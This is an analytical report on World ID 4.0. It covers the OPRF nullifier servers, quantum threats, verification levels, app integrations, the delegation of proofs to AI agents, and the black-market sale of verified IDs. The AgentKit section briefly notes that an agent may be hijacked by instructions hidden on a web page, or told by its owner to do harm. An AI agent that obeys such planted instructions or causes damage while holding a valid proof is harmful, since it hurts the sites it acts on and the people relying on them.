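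Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026) examined whether the circuits enforce the right equations, so it doesn't settle the matter. The auditors found six faults, none rated above medium, and TACEO fixed them all. Three were in a key-generation method that the deployed system didn't use. The auditors didn't review the verifier, which must perform several checks that the circuits omit, and recommended assessing it separately.

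Adding a secret from Ana's phone to the formula would stop the guessing, but she would again have to keep a secret forever, because losing it would change her nullifiers. World has in effect replaced many small risks, one for each phone, with one large risk that is less likely to materialise. Depending on who runs the servers, that may well be sensible for people who lose phones far more often than well-run servers are compromised.

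### Who runs the nodes

TACEO opened its network to other applications in March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported. TACEO named nine initial operators, including the infrastructure companies Nethermind and P2P.org, the Czech Technical University in Prague and Graz University of Technology. Operators need permission to join. TACEO says that World uses the network in production, but its list doesn't show which operators hold shares of World's keys. Nethermind also takes part in the iris comparison, so the two systems are not entirely separate.

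The code reads the threshold from a contract called OprfKeyRegistry. The numbers in TACEO's articles are examples, not World's setting. TACEO gives "5 of 8" for its public test network, where any five nodes could rebuild the key and four failures would stop the service. In a calculation for 13 nodes around the world, raising the threshold from 7 to 9 increased the delay from about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Avoiding that extra delay is a weaker reason for a low threshold than avoiding outages, which a high threshold makes more likely and during which nobody can produce a new nullifier.

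Nodes that follow the rules don't learn Ana's account number or her nullifier. They do receive the site's ID, the action and the time, and they can see her internet address unless something hides it, such as World ID's optional relay. Under Semaphore, the phone computed the nullifier by itself, without sending any of this to a server. Phones still need a Merkle path. The World Foundation runs servers that supply it, and developers can run their own.

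The nodes could regularly replace all the shares, while keeping the same key, to defend against an attacker who steals shares one at a time. TACEO recommends this, but the code Least Authority reviewed did not yet include it. Replacing the key itself is much harder, since a new key gives everyone new nullifiers. It also wouldn't protect past activity, because the old key would still match the old records.

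### Quantum computers

The nodes publish a public key, which is a known point multiplied by k. A large enough quantum computer could efficiently recover k from this key without the nodes' help. The computer's owner could then run the search described above on nullifiers that sites had stored years earlier.

IPTF also warns about recorded requests to the nodes. That danger looks smaller, because for every account there is some β that would have produced the same disguised point, so even a quantum computer couldn't identify the account from the point alone.

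Semaphore's old nullifiers would protect privacy against quantum computers much better than version 4.0's, because they are hashes of long random secrets, and quantum computers are known to speed up guessing only modestly.

A quantum computer could break BN254 and produce false proofs in both designs. In version 4.0, it could also forge the signatures of issuers and authenticators. Unlike the loss of anonymity, forgery would become a threat only once such a computer existed, and World could prepare by changing the proof system before then. World has begun work on a candidate, ProveKit, which is meant to resist quantum computers and needs no trusted setup. The Block (2026) reported benchmarks in which an ordinary phone made a proof in seconds and a cheap one in less than half a minute. A new proof system would not protect the OPRF key, however. That would require a quantum-resistant OPRF,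 which IPTF describes as still a subject of research.

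## Verification levels, outside apps and borrowed IDs

How useful a proof is to the coffee chain depends on the credential behind it. World ID has offered five main verification levels, and the app decides which to accept.

| Level | What World checks | What a second one takes | What it shows to be unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The phone has no World ID yet | Another phone | A phone |
| Selfie | A living face is in front of the camera | Possibly nothing, or a convincing fake | Nothing for certain |
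| Document | An official document, such as a passport | Another document or a good forgery | A document |
| Document with chip | The signed data on a passport's chip | Another genuine passport | A passport |
| Orb | A living person whose irises match nobody on file | Another person's help, or a matching error | A person |

Selfies are a poor way to check that nobody enrols twice, even if the system compares each new selfie with everyone else's. Wang and colleagues tested this with a public face-recognition model from 2018. With only 1,645 people enrolled and the model's usual threshold, it wrongly matched 83 percent of newcomers to someone already enrolled. A stricter threshold turned fewer newcomers away but let more people enrol twice. The test used web photos of celebrities, so selfies taken under controlled conditions would probably do better.

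An app that accepts several verification levels is only as well protected as the weakest one allows. If the coffee chain accepts both Orb and device credentials, Ana can claim one voucher with her Orb-verified ID and another with a device credential from an old phone. An early developer guide, Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood*, recommended requiring the Orb wherever users stood to gain money and suggested that a device check might be enough for social media.

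### How the levels changed

That guide rated the device check "weak", while Worldcoin's *Core Concepts*, which was online in March 2025, rated it "medium". The first guide is undated, but its rating almost certainly came first, because it calls the login service "Sign In with Worldcoin", which the company was calling "Sign in with World ID" by December 2023. Another edition of the guide, also with the "weak" rating, calls the device credential "World ID Lite". That name is consistent with Binance's *Worldcoin launches World ID 2.0*, which describes levels running from "lite" to "maximum". The description of the check hardly changed between the two ratings, so the higher rating isn't evidence that the check improved.

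Version 2.0 was released in December 2023. Some later articles confuse the numbering. *World ID 2.0* (Lourdesamy, 2026), for example, describes the standalone app and accounts that arrived with version 4.0. Worldcoin originally announced version 2.0 with a device check, an Orb check, and an Orb check with face authentication for high-security uses. Nearly five million people had a World ID at the time, and just over half of them had been to an Orb, so the device level let apps reach the rest.

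The announcement also listed ready-made integrations with Shopify, Mercado Libre, Minecraft, Reddit and Telegram. However, an integration did not imply a partnership with the company or its endorsement, according to a footnote that named Reddit, Shopify and Microsoft among others. CoinDesk (2023) reported that the integrations "could eventually" let some users log in with a World ID.

World ID added passports a year later. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* describes a pilot in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea that let people add a chip-enabled passport without visiting an Orb. By November 2025, World ID's documentation rated both kinds of document check "high", even though the signed data on a chip is much harder to forge than a printed page.

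In April 2026 World presented a shorter list of verification levels. According to Biometric Update, they are a selfie (lowest), an official ID (medium) and the Orb (high). The device check still exists, since worldprompts, an outside setup guide for version 4.0, gives developers a choice between "Device" and "Orb".

### Adding World ID to an app

For the coffee chain, the work under version 4.0 looks roughly like this:

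1. A developer registers the chain in World's portal, which gives it an ID and a secret key for signing requests.
2. The developer names an action, such as "open-account", and chooses a level. The name must be identical in the portal and in the site's code, or verification fails.
3. When Ana signs up, she approves the site's signed request and her authenticator returns a proof.
4. The site checks the proof through World's server or, if the app runs on a blockchain, with a smart contract.
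5. The site stores the nullifier, or turns Ana away if its database already holds it.

The chain itself is responsible for the last step. If its code looks up the number and stores it in separate steps, two requests sent at the same moment can both pass. World's cryptography would not prevent this, because both proofs would be valid.

### The integrations of 2026

Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Zoom, Docusign and Tinder had "announced support" for parts of World ID. The phrase covers very different stages of adoption. The table gives the latest reported status of each integration, mostly from Axios in April and *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026).

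| Company | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Badge for callers who pass a face match | Live for enterprise customers since 18 October |
| Tinder | Showing that a real person is behind a profile | Piloted in Japan; US expansion announced in April |
| Docusign | Showing that a human is behind a signature | In test in April |
| Okta and Vercel | Showing that a human approved an AI system's action | In development in April |
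| VanEck | Orb in the office for enrolling employees | In test in April; adopting the Zoom badge in October |
| Bain Capital, Pantera Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake | Zoom badge | Named as first "design partners" in October |

Docusign's version adds to the company's existing identity checks rather than replacing them, according to Mobile ID World. This seems sensible, since an anonymous proof can't show who signed a contract.

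No bank has publicly confirmed that it uses World ID. Tools for Humanity presented a package for banks in October, but Torpey cites The Block as noting that the company named no bank as a customer. Some of the financial firms involved have a stake in the project's success. Pantera led the July sale of WLD, and Bain Capital's crypto arm bought tokens in that sale and an earlier one in May 2025. Their interest is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a bank that has no such stake would be.

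A single check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Anyone who took over the account during that time would presumably appear with the badge. Hosts can ask for a fresh check during a call, for example before someone authorises a payment, and they probably should for large payments.

Financial firms plan to enrol staff at Orbs in their own offices. An employee whose manager expects them to have a badge may not feel free to refuse a scan. Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy regulator have already found that offering people tokens undermined their consent to being scanned.

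The figures for overall use are hard to interpret. In April, UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* reported more than 150 million uses of World ID credentials, and in July the foundation reported 475 million proofs. The two figures probably count different things, although use may have tripled in three months. Neither figure separates use in outside apps from use in World's own. The number of people verified at an Orb rose from 12 million to 18 million in the year to April.

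### Delegating a proof to an AI agent

Many of the new integrations concern AI agents, programs that book, buy and browse on someone's behalf. World launched AgentKit for such agents in March 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz's *AI Agents Need Proof of Humanity*, AgentKit works with x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare, and lets an agent carry proof that a unique, verified human backs it.

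Delegation can work using the protocol's existing parts. Ana's agent has its own key pair. Ana makes a proof with the agent's public key as the signal, which is an attached message that nobody can alter. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A restaurant's booking site can then verify that one enrolled account authorised this agent. If Ana sends 10,000 agents, their proofs all have the same nullifier, so the site can limit them to one person's quota.

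This solves a problem for sites that give each person a free trial or a limited number of bookings. But the proof doesn't show how the agent will behave. Ana may have told it to do something harmful, or someone may have hijacked it with instructions hidden on a web page, and the proof would look the same. If the agent causes damage, the site can block Ana's nullifier but can't find out whom to bill. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Shorr of Tools for Humanity introduced Agent Kit with the words "We don't want Skynet", a reference to the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Limiting the number of agents per person would do little against one dangerous agent with a genuine owner.

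The tools planned with Okta and Vercel are meant to confirm that a human approved certain actions. This suits a large payment better than a standing permission does. But unless the tool also checks the person's face, it can confirm only that someone with access to an enrolled account approved.

### World IDs for sale

Whether or not an agent is involved, a proof without a face check shows only that an enrolled account approved a request. The account's owner may have been somewhere else. The project's whitepaper, as reproduced in WorldDAO's *Operations*, lists the sale and theft of identities among the ways to acquire a World ID fraudulently, alongside compromised Orbs and dishonest issuers.

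People were selling World IDs before the token launched. In 2023 The Block reported signs of a black market among people in China, who could not sign up themselves. The sellers were in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere, and the price was as low as $30, according to Gizmodo. Worldcoin replied that the buyers were getting verified World IDs, not iris scans. That is worse for the protocol, because a buyer can produce valid proofs with a World ID but not with a picture of an eye. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin project incentivizes a black market for biometric data* put the payout that came with an account at about $20, so anyone who paid $30 was probably betting that the token would rise.

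Worldcoin told Quartz that it had detected several hundred cases of fraud, a small number compared with the more than 1.7 million people then signed up. But when someone willingly sells their World ID, the sale is hard to detect because the buyer's proofs look exactly like the seller's.

The best-documented case comes from Singapore, where police arrested four men and one woman in August 2024. According to preliminary findings (Singapore Police Force, 2024), three of the men recruited people to sign up for Worldcoin, then bought their accounts and tokens for cash. They passed some of these on to the other two suspects. Catenaa's *Singapore Police Probe Worldcoin Account Sales Amid Scrutiny* (2024) adds that police seized 200 phones. Each World ID was tied to a single device at the time, which may explain why the group had so many phones.

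The following month a minister told parliament that police were investigating seven people (The Star, *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*, 2024). The suspected offence in both cases was providing payment services without a licence. The company told DL News that it had no connection with the people under investigation.

In April 2026, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT published a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for much less, as little as $0.50 each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. This is weak evidence, because the screenshot shows a listing rather than a completed sale, and the report doesn't establish that the accounts had Orb credentials. Crypto News Navigator calls them "KYC-verified", a term for checks of legal identity, which an Orb doesn't perform.

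At $30 per World ID, a cheat would have to spend $15,000 to collect 500 of the coffee chain's $10 vouchers, three times what the vouchers are worth. At $0.50 each, the IDs would cost $250. Even a $30 ID could be profitable if used on many sites, since it works once on each. Ten similar offers would bring in $100 per ID.

Much less has been reported publicly about renting and coercion. CovertSwarm, a security company, names both as risks. Renting would be hard to detect because the owner keeps the phone and approves requests for a fee. The closest documented parallel is still Idena, where "puppeteers" controlled pools of real people's accounts.

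### Face Auth, enclaves and a return to the Orb

World's main safeguard against borrowed IDs is Face Auth. The Orb signs a picture of the user's face, and the phone stores it. When an app requests Face Auth, the phone takes a selfie and compares it with that picture. World ID's product page says this "ensures" that only the person who verified at an Orb can use the ID.

The whitepaper is more cautious. It concedes that a phone gives less assurance than an Orb that a living person is present, because ordinary phone cameras are less advanced and it is hard to guarantee that a phone runs the check without interference. Someone who has bought a World ID may well control the phone it is on, and could try to feed the app a generated video or alter the software. The whitepaper suggests that phones might one day run the checks inside a zero-knowledge proof. This would show that the phone did the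 comparison correctly, but not that the selfie came from its camera.

Worldcoin announced face authentication in December 2023 and first piloted it, as Face Auth, in September 2024. In November 2025, World ID's documentation still marked the verification level that combines Face Auth with the Orb as "coming soon".

Two draft specifications, WIP-201 and WIP-202, would move the comparison to the cloud. Wang and colleagues describe a design in which images go to an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. A zero-knowledge proof ties the result to the user's credential and the particular request. A buyer could no longer cheat by changing the matching software on the phone. However, if the phone still takes the picture, the enclave has to detect fake video itself.

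The enclave design offers less privacy than Face Auth because it sends face images to a remote machine instead of comparing them on the user's phone. Users would have to trust the chip's maker, the code inside the enclave and whoever maintains it. Tiago Sada's assurance, reported by Nusca, that "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo" would depend on the enclave staying secure.

Neither check stops an owner who cooperates, but both make cheating more expensive. Buying 500 IDs once would no longer be enough, because all 500 owners would have to show their faces whenever a site asked. An iris check at an Orb would be harder to fool than a selfie, but few people would travel to one to collect a voucher.

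The whitepaper also proposes letting people return to an Orb to get a new World ID and deactivate the old one. This helps victims of theft and makes buying an ID riskier, since the seller can cancel it after taking the money. Under the older design, it could also increase the supply of IDs for sale, because each reset brought new nullifiers and let a seller sell again. Version 4.0 prevents this when the seller recovers the same account. The seller can then lock the buyer out but can't collect a second voucher.
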